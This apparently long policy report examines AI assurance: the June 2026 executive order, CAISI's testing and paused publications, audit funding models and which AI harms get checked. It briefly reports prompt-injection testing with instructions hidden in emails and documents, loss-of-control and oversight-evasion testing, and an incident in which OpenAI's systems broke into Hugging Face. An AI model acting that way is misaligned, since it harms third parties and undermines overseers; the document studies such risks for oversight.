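In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The signed order asks developers for no more than 30 days of access to a model before its release. An earlier draft had asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

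The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of sensitive networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
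3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

The order also states that none of this creates a licence or permit for releasing AI. The White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

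The threshold depends on cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process even if it were very good at manipulating teenagers or explaining how to make a toxin. The Congressional Research Service says the process could also miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also relies on agencies' existing funds.

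A voluntary process avoids the drawbacks of a compulsory licence, which could delay useful products and give officials a veto over what companies publish. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary design but worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

That concern has some basis. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The Congressional Research Service notes that the government also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber skills. A developer in a dispute with the White House might take part in testing to repair relations, or hold back to avoid giving officials more material to use against it. Either way, politics would influence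 which models the government gets to test.

### The pause on publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which cited growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing and share its findings inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

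Keeping tests secret stops criminals from learning attack methods and developers from training models to pass. But when the results are secret too, a buyer cannot tell a model that did well from one that nobody tested. Job applicants in New York have a similar problem when they search for a bias audit and find none.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to the two White House officials responsible, asking them to let the centre publish as far as possible because open findings help researchers and companies (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He particularly valued its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which help businesses learn about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

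The pause was partial. On 17 July NIST released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The centre has also continued to issue general guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft advice about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do.

### What the GLM-5.2 assessment covered

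GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI put a copy on its own servers without needing permission from Z.ai. CAISI's 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows what it looks for when it controls the scope itself.

| Subject | What the centre did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | Ran benchmarks in cyber, software, science and maths | Similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
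| Cyberattack skills | Set security puzzles and asked the model to build attacks on the software that runs code in the Chrome browser | Similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older |
| Resistance to hijacking | Hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents | Publicly known attacks never worked; custom attacks took longer to succeed than on other open-weight models |
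| Safeguards | Asked for help with cyberattacks and sensitive biology | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten attack-building tasks; answered more biology questions than American models |

The centre's work looks careful. It used Z.ai's own instructions for the maths tests, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up the model correctly. It also challenged Z.ai's claim that the model falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, rating it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Outsiders cannot repeat that test because the centre has not released it.

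The report did not cover whether GLM-5.2 treats men and women differently, gives bad medical advice or reveals personal information. An employer thinking of using the model to read job applications would learn that it might be hard to hijack with a malicious CV, but not whether it favours some applicants.

The choice of a Chinese model has both political and practical explanations. A report showing that a Chinese model lags behind American ones suits an administration that wants to lead the world in AI, and the centre's mandate requires such comparisons. But open-weight models are also the easiest to test and write about, because their developers have no confidential information to protect. The report includes some scores for American models too. On the browser test, for example, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%. However, these scores compare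 the models' abilities, and no American model got its own public assessment here.

### Who does the centre report to?

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

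In October The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' summary of that story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move followed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and would bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions about AI.

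In an Associated Press story of 8 November, two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics told the AP that the administration might politicise the centre's decisions, or that findings could be softened to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring more attention and money. The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

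The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership".

The reporting line alone does not show that anyone changed a finding. Elected leaders have a legitimate interest in how public agencies spend money, and officials who make decisions about AI need to hear what the testers find. But outsiders can't check the findings. The US road safety agency also belongs to the executive branch, but it publishes its crash-test data, so a carmaker or a university can dispute a result. Outsiders could challenge the AI centre's results in the same way if it published its reports.

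Money also limits what the centre can do. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request could reflect concern about safety, but a respected federal tester might also suit OpenAI better than fifty different state laws.

### Governments as buyers and conveners

Governments can also influence assurance as buyers, by making testing part of procurement. NIST lists an agreement under which the American centre will support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI through USAi, a government platform. A public buyer could ask about ordinary faults such as wrong answers, since its own staff would have to deal with them.

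In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants, including Changi General Hospital and the bank Standard Chartered, tested finished applications in their real settings, while the British and American institutes mostly test the underlying models.

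Participants found that ready-made test data seldom suited their needs, and that checking only the final answer could miss errors in earlier steps. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records needs to know whether a summary leaves out an allergy, which a test of general medical knowledge would not reveal.

The pilot covered everyday failures that security institutes have little reason to examine. But the organisations volunteered, and companies that volunteer probably have fewer serious faults than those that don't. The participants also helped decide which risks mattered, as a paying client does.

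The British government has also put money into the private market. Its 2025 roadmap promised an £11 million fund to develop new assurance techniques, and an earlier competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, paid for four projects on bias, including one on automated CV screening. Such grants can give auditors better tests for discrimination, but they do not require companies that make hiring software to use them.

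### Which checks should governments do themselves?

Governments could run audits themselves, leave them to private firms or divide the work. To inform that choice, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how much of the work public bodies do in nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants. It splits each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

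Public bodies did more when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks were uncertain, when checking a company's claims was expensive, and when the audit involved sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. The aviation regulator, for example, is heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

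Advanced AI scores highly on most of these measures, but some checks are more sensitive than others. Stein and colleagues recommend dividing them as follows:

| Type of check | What the assessor does | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Checks whether the company follows its own risk procedures | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Security audit | Checks whether outsiders could steal the model or its data | Private auditors under public oversight |
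| Black-box evaluation | Questions the model and sees only its answers | Private evaluators under public oversight |
| Safety-critical grey-box or white-box evaluation | Tests for severe harms with partial or full access to the model's inner workings | Public bodies, directly involved |

The main argument for private firms is efficiency. Accountants and security companies already know how to inspect procedures and networks, while a government would have to hire and train people to do the same work. Private auditors can also add staff quickly when the number of models rises. Supporters of public bodies argue that commercial conflicts of interest do the most damage where a mistake could kill many people, and that developers should not have to share their most sensitive information with numerous competing firms.

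The study describes how existing regimes divide the work but does not measure which arrangements prevent the most harm. A public regulator can also delegate much of its role, as the aviation regulator did when it let Boeing certify most of the 737 MAX's parts itself. Stein and colleagues treat public bodies as highly independent, which is fair if the worry is pressure from the company under audit. But their three-step method does not consider pressure from politicians, which the American centre has faced since 2024.

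They do recommend some protections, including that public bodies have guaranteed access to models and that governments connect audit results to public disclosure and enforcement. The June 2026 order provides none of these, since access is voluntary, the benchmarks are classified and a bad result does not block a release. They also suggest paying for public testing with a mix of taxes and industry fees, which could make an institute's income less dependent on each year's budget.

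Staffing may be the hardest part of Stein and colleagues' plan. They estimate, very roughly, that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. If each cost $200,000 a year, the American centre's whole $10 million would pay for 50, with nothing left for computing.

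## Which harms are checked often, and which rarely?

Individual cases can show how a payer steers an assessment, but not how often a harm goes unchecked across the field. Several research teams have tried to measure that frequency, using material that ranged from developers' reports to test questions. None of them sorted the assessments by payer.

### Developers' reports and outside evaluations

The broadest comparison covers foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products such as chatbots. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them papers and leaderboards by outsiders. They gathered these between July and October 2025 and searched all of them for seven subjects.

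| Subject | Developers' release reports that mentioned it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost of building and running the model | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental impact | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

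An outside paper that tested ten models counts as ten evaluations. Even so, sensitive content accounts for half of all outside evaluations, and nobody outside the developers evaluated labour.

The team also scored each report for detail, from 0 for no mention of a subject to 3 for a test that readers could properly interpret. A vague line such as "we check for bias" scored 1. Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' reports 0.77, but part of this gap comes from the scoring method. Outside papers were counted only if they had evaluated a subject, while developers scored 0 for subjects they didn't mention. Release reports averaged about 0.56, with two-thirds of their entries blank. Those that did address a subject averaged about 1.7, which halves the gap but is still well below the average for outside evaluations.

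Developers' reporting on the environment has fallen sharply, from an average score of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad. The researchers also report a decline for bias, but that trend is less clear. The bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter they studied, its highest level since early 2023, although only 11 models came out in that quarter.

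These figures measure whether a report describes a test, not how good the test was. The team left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because those groups mostly test for dangers such as biological weapons. Some members of the team had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, though the team applied the same procedure to all of them.

### Other counts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, read 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and noted which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Among the top 100, 41% mentioned discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, and 26% loss of privacy. Only 6% mentioned people relying too much on AI, 4% dangerous capabilities, and 3% unemployment or inequality. Thirty-two percent mentioned no AI risk.

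The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts on how severe each risk would be by 2030. The rank correlation was −0.16, too close to zero to show a relationship in either direction. It would be close to 1 if companies mentioned the worst risks most. Of the 13 companies that build general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. A company may acknowledge a risk without checking for it, or test for one it never mentions. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers that were not publicly listed.

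One count of testing tools probably makes security look more neglected than it is. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 938 tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Most of the tools dealt with transparency, fairness or robustness, and few with security or the environment. But the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites a 2026 count of 111 AI security providers in Britain, up from 66 a year earlier. Security firms probably don't think of their products as "trustworthy AI" tools, so many of those products may be missing from the catalogue.

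*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the risks listed in the EU's code of practice. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

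That zero depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly 60% of the questions came from a single general-knowledge exam, and the team left out SecureBio, a specialist biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use. More public tests have also appeared since. By September 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) had drawn on 19 public benchmarks to cover all four risks that the code names, including loss of control. Coverage is still uneven within these risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones, and that they sometimes withhold sensitive results. Public counts therefore miss some of this work.

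Papers at leading AI conferences rarely deal with harm to people's mental health or thinking skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of these papers. In 2025 the conferences published about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety, and ten dealt with these harms. Documents from seven major model developers also gave the subject little space. A keyword search will miss some papers, and psychologists usually publish elsewhere, but the people who design AI tests mostly read and write for these conferences.

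Older reviews found similar gaps. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a 2023 finding that evaluations concentrated on what text models could do and neglected their effects on people and society. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a 2024 review that sorted 435 audit tools by the stage of an audit they support, starting with the discovery of harms.

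### Which payers cover which harms?

Nobody has counted assessments by payer, so the ratings below are judgements based on these counts and on what is known about particular audits, standards, insurance schemes and test reports. "Common" means that the assessments a payer funds routinely check for the harm. "Occasional" means several known cases, and "rare" means one or two cases or a requirement that a company can meet with paperwork alone. "No evidence" means no known cases, although private ones may exist.

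| Harm | Auditee | Customer | Insurer | Government | Philanthropy | Nobody (unpaid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Common | No evidence | Common | Common | Rare | Occasional |
| Privacy | Occasional | No evidence | Common | No evidence | No evidence | Occasional |
| Accuracy | Common | Occasional | Common | Occasional | Occasional | Common |
| Discrimination | Common | Occasional | Occasional | Rare | Occasional | Common |
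| Dangerous capabilities | Occasional | No evidence | Rare | Common | Common | Occasional |
| Loss of control | Rare | No evidence | Rare | Occasional | Common | Occasional |
| Labour conditions | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Environment | Rare | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Occasional |
| Mental health | Occasional | No evidence | No evidence | Rare | No evidence | Rare |
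| Other harm to non-users | Occasional | No evidence | Rare | Occasional | No evidence | Rare |

Customers care about security, but they usually expect the supplier to pay for a SOC 2 report, so those checks are counted under the auditee. The customer column is the least certain because buyers rarely publish their tests.

Checks paid for by auditees are rated "occasional" for mental health only because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for audits that cover risks to children and public health. No similar duty applies to a small company that sells a companion chatbot. Government-funded checks are rated "rare" because of the UK institute's survey on emotional support, which is very different from testing a product.

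Even risks that are checked often can be checked narrowly. Non-profits often test for loss of control, but Charnock and colleagues point out that external evaluators have mostly tested models from the outside and before release. These tests reveal little about the AI systems a developer runs internally.

The last row covers people who never use the system and whom the other rows miss, such as women and children whose faces appear in fake sexual images. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) searched the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators for any mention of child sexual abuse material. Only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on it, and several widely used generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no such documentation at all. These companies may have safeguards that they don't describe, but outsiders have no way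 to know.

### Why do some harms get so little attention?

A harm may be neglected because it is hard to measure, no law requires a check, there is no standard to check against, too few people have the skills, or no payer gains from the answer. Each explanation fits at least one row of the table, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations lead to different predictions.

One likely reason mental health harms are rarely checked is that they are hard to measure. An assessor can run thousands of prompts in an afternoon and count the hateful replies, but dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks or months. If 5% of people became dependent on a chatbot's current version and 7% on a new one, researchers would need to follow about 2,200 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses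 the term "trajectory neglect" for the mistake of judging a system safe for long-term use because a sample of its replies looked fine. The paper adds that a change in a user is not always harmful. Companion chatbots, for example, have briefly reduced loneliness in some studies, so researchers must first decide which outcome counts as harm. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that tests with simulated users cannot replace studies of real users, because some harms emerge only as a system adapts to a particular person.

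Labour conditions are also hard to measure, because outsiders can't tell how many people labelled a model's training data, in which countries or for what pay, unless the developer discloses it.

Developers' incentives are a likelier cause of the decline in environmental reporting than difficulty with measurement. Developers knew how to estimate their models' energy use in 2022 but have since mostly stopped publishing the results. Some data-centre companies withhold details needed for a precise estimate, but they also did so when reporting was common.

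Nearly all of New York's hiring audits leave out age, which the law does not require them to cover. An auditor would calculate the impact ratio for older applicants with the same formula, skills and 0.8 benchmark used for race and sex. Employers may not always know applicants' ages, but they often lack data on race and sex too. Problems with measurement, standards or skills are therefore less likely to explain the omission. The remaining explanations are that employers have no legal duty to check for age bias or would not benefit from doing so.

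Testing for loss of control is evidence against the legal explanation. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that none of the US state committee reports on AI it examined discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the comparable research papers did. Non-profits were already testing for this risk because donors wanted to know about it, even though there was no legal duty, no agreed standard and few trained assessors. Law therefore seems to explain which checks companies buy better than which checks donors fund. Official concern may do little to change companies' behaviour without a legal duty. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), 37% of 684 federal documents gave at least some coverage to the danger of developers racing each other to release unsafe systems. None of the 100 largest companies in Saeri and colleagues' study acknowledged that risk.

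Audits can also comply with a standard and still be inadequate, as *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) found for software that matches DNA from crime scenes. The paper draws on earlier work warning that vague standards, or standards that the audited company helped to define, can lend credibility to a poor system. Researchers could test whether standards matter on their own by finding a harm that gained a standard but no law, and counting the tests for it before and after the standard appeared.

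Assurance providers told the DRCF that it was hard to find staff with all the expertise they needed, and that even large firms might lack specialists in areas such as face recognition. This shortage can cause some harms to be neglected, but it can also result from low demand for checking them. The number of AI security providers in Britain grew by two-thirds in about a year, which suggests that people acquire the skills when customers will pay, although some of the increase may come from a better search for providers. techUK also lists weak market incentives among the reasons why assurance firms do not develop tools for new AI capabilities. A government could test whether low demand contributes to the shortage by offering a fair price for, say, 20 assessments of chatbot dependence and seeing whether competent teams applied.

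The payer explanation is consistent with all these comparisons and with what developers say. One told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another interviewee said companies concentrate on toxic content because it is part of their models of corporate risk, while bias affects their reputation less. A chatbot company has even less reason to measure users' dependence on its product, since dependent users are loyal customers.

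The payer explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact, because if nobody checks a harm, it is easy to say that nobody gained from checking it. A proper test needs a prediction made in advance. Families have recently filed many lawsuits over harm linked to chatbots, which gives developers and insurers a new financial reason to care about mental health. If tests for mental health harms become common over the next two years while the methods stay as laborious as they are now, the payer explanation will look stronger. If the tests stay rare despite large settlements, difficulty of measurement will look like the better explanation.

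The neglect of mental health is harder to explain at universities. Academics don't need a client's permission to study it, yet they contributed hardly anything on it to the AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics often follow the industry's lead because companies have most of the computing power and money, and that the pressure to publish favours problems with quick results. They acknowledge that these reasons rest largely on their own perception. If they are right, companies can influence academic research without funding it.

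### What do unpaid checkers find?

"Unpaid" here means that nobody commissioned the assessment. Most of the academics and journalists who do this work draw a salary, but the company they examine did not choose them and often did not agree to be examined. An assessment without the company's consent is called an adversarial audit.

Face recognition is the best-known example. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software that Microsoft, IBM and another company were selling. It misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also discusses outside audits that found bias in Twitter's automatic image cropping and in Dutch student grants.

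pymetrics, the maker of the hiring games, provides a rare chance to compare paid and unpaid work on the same company. The paid auditors did not make a mistake, but their contract left out models already in use, which is where academics later found large racial gaps in some positions.

Unpaid work has gaps of its own, because researchers tend to study famous models. Reuel and colleagues counted 242 outside evaluations of Google's models and three of Baidu's, though their search also favoured well-known developers. Unpaid researchers can also stop at any time, whereas a certifier has to return every year.

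Lack of access is the main limit on outside audits. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that few have succeeded, and that secrecy often keeps journalists, campaigners and academics from learning even basic facts about a system, let alone obtaining records of individual decisions.

Some harms can be checked with less access than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models with different amounts of bias, then simulated auditors with different resources. Asking more questions and using more computing power improved estimates of how differently a model treated two groups more than looking inside the model did. But when the simulated developer cheated by passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, looking inside was decisive. An outsider may be able to measure bias by asking the model questions,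 but will struggle to tell whether the company has rigged the test. The models in the study were tiny, with five inputs each, and a real auditor of hiring software would first need permission to submit test applications.

Outside researchers can face restrictions on what they check even when a company invites them in. After OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

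Legal protection for testers is also weakest for the harms that paying clients neglect. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that legal protections cover people who test software for security flaws, but do not clearly cover those who test AI for bias, toxic content or other harmful output. Inioluwa Deborah Raji added that auditors have no protection against retaliation. For example, a researcher who finds that hiring software leaks passwords can report it under well-established rules, but one who submits 500 invented applications to see whether it rejects people with career gaps may be breaking the company's terms of use, with much less legal protection.

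## Would other ways of paying change what gets checked?

Stronger legal protection would let more unpaid researchers test hiring software from outside, but it would not pay them or give them access to the company's records. Other proposals would change who pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues list the main candidates in an appendix: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors, a levy on the whole industry, or a mixture. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because it gives the assessor more reason to be accurate than to please the client. But they don't recommend any model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

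A developer that no longer pays can still influence an assessment if it picks the assessor, limits the questions or keeps the report private. The table therefore compares the proposals on these three points as well as on who pays.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who picks the assessor? | Who sets the scope? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voluntary audit | The developer | The developer | The developer and the assessor | Whoever the developer chooses |
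| Pooled fund | AI companies, perhaps with philanthropists | The fund | The assessor, using methods the fund approves | No rule proposed |
| Federal clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Accredited auditors, under minimum standards | Not one of the main recommendations |
| Licensed assessor (federal draft) | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The law, which limits it to catastrophic risks | A government centre, and state attorneys general who opt in |
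| Designated assessor (California) | Usually the developer | The developer | The developer and the assessor, unless another law sets it | Whoever the contract or another law allows |
| Customer or public buyer | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, within the access it can get | The buyer |

### Paying into a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, similar to the average audit fee at America's largest listed companies. Six companies paying $10 million each would raise $60 million, six times the yearly budget of the US government's testing centre.

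The main benefit of having a fund assign the work is that a client could no longer drop a strict assessor or shop around for a lenient one. In the hiring software example, the auditor put £162,000 of future profit at risk by reporting a fault. None of that profit would be at risk if the fund assigned work without considering whether clients liked the auditor's reports.

But the fund would be a much bigger client than any single company. Suppose it gives an audit firm ten jobs a year, each with the same £60,000 profit, so that the firm's future profits from the fund are worth £5.4 million. If a strict report lowered the firm's chance of keeping this work by only 5 percentage points, it would cost the firm £270,000 in expected profit. Auditors could therefore face more pressure than they do now if developers gained control of the fund.

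Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. They also want the fund to rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference. Drawing assessors by lot from a qualified list would add protection, because the managers could not quietly stop using a strict assessor, though someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

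In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal version that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they want agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing. This might make it harder for politicians to influence individual findings. But the government would still oversee the clearinghouse, and a White House that wanted softer audits could try to influence its rules or leadership.

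The opt-in fee makes the clearinghouse easier to start, since companies would have less reason to fight it. But a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would need a law.

At least one developer, Anthropic, supports shared funding. In June 2026 it called for government or pooled money to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for California lawmakers. Anthropic also wanted evaluators to be free to publish their concerns, as long as they left out confidential information.

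A fund could pay costs that developers now cover. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is 4% of a $10 million contribution. But paying these costs would not make OpenAI open its records or let investigators question the main model involved. Membership rules could require that, so a developer that disliked an assessor could refuse access only by leaving the fund.

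### Licensing the assessors

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) in June 2026. It would require a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed independent verification organisation every six months. A developer that failed to do so could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, compared with New York's maximum of $1,500 for a missing bias audit.

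To get a licence, an assessor would submit its proposed tests and methods to the director of the government's AI testing centre. The director would have to find that the methods were adequate for every type of catastrophic risk in the bill and that the assessor was independent of the AI industry. The independence condition could be hard to apply, because an assessor with no shares in any developer might still depend on six of them for its whole income.

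The draft addresses some of the ways a client can narrow an audit. Developers would have to give assessors unredacted records and access to staff, and the assessor's report would have to describe any significant limit on scope or access. The director could order another audit to check the first one's findings. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. It would then lose every client, so a lenient report would be much riskier than in an unlicensed market.

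Another clause reduces assessors' legal risk. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, a small evaluator might refuse the work because it could not pay a billion-dollar claim. But it also means that a careless assessor would mainly have to fear the director rather than the courts.

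The scope is also narrow, and would exclude a chatbot that left 100,000 teenagers dependent on it. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It must also come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, a model carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

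Reports would go to the centre and be exempt from freedom of information requests. The centre would publish only combined findings, so an employer could not learn which developer had done badly. The draft would therefore give the government better information but give buyers little. It would also rely heavily on the centre, and officials paused the centre's public reports in the same month. The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

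California's version leaves more to the company being assessed. The law's text, posted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), lets an independent verification organisation accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Each organisation must report yearly on changes to its funding that affect its independence. No company has to hire one. A company that does may get some benefit in court, where the audit will count as relevant evidence but will not settle the case.

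An earlier version of the bill would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law gives the work to a state agency, whose working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers will bring knowledge that the agency lacks, but their employers will also have a say in who may assess those companies.

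### Letting buyers pay

According to the AI news site The Decoder, Brundage's institute, AVERI, argues that business customers and insurers could push developers towards outside audits even without a government mandate. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence.

Buyers who pay for an audit want to hear about faults, so this arrangement deals well with lenient reports and with developers shopping for a favourable assessor. Its weakness is cost. If 50 employers use the same hiring software and a proper audit costs £40,000, separate audits would cost them £2 million in total for much the same work. Sharing one audit would cost each employer £800, but each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

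A large public buyer can avoid this problem by requiring the audit in its contract and publishing the report. For example, a city buying hiring software could demand a test for age bias. Private buyers have less reason to pay for checks that mainly help rejected applicants.

Insurers also want accurate findings, which is why Brundage and colleagues call them natural payers for audits. But they would have little reason to pay for checks on catastrophes or on small, widespread losses.

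### Rules for auditors whose clients still pay

Client payment will probably remain common because it needs no new institution, but several rules could make it safer. The table applies some of them to the hiring software auditor, using the same invented figures as before, with an expected cost of £100,000 for softening a finding and £10,000 for leaving a harm out of scope.

| Rule | Future profit a strict auditor risks | Does softening a finding pay? | Does leaving out a harm pay? |
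|---|---|---|---|
| No rule; the firm also earns £60,000 a year advising the client | £324,000 | Yes | Yes |
| No consulting for the same client | £162,000 | Yes | Yes |
| No consulting, and a three-year limit: first year | £30,780 | No | Yes |
| No consulting, and a three-year limit: last year | £0 | No | No |
| No consulting, and an overseer rechecks a fifth of audits | £162,000 | No, because the expected cost rises to at least £1 million | Yes |

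A ban on consulting halves the money at stake in this example but does not make honesty profitable. Requiring clients to change auditors regularly does more, because an auditor who must leave soon has fewer future fees to protect. Yet a three-year limit did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. A new auditor must also learn the client's systems and may miss things the previous one understood.

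The overseer has the biggest effect on soft findings. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation, with the government approving its standards. Rechecking audits would not by itself widen a narrow scope, so the overseer would also need the power to reject an audit that ignored an obvious harm.

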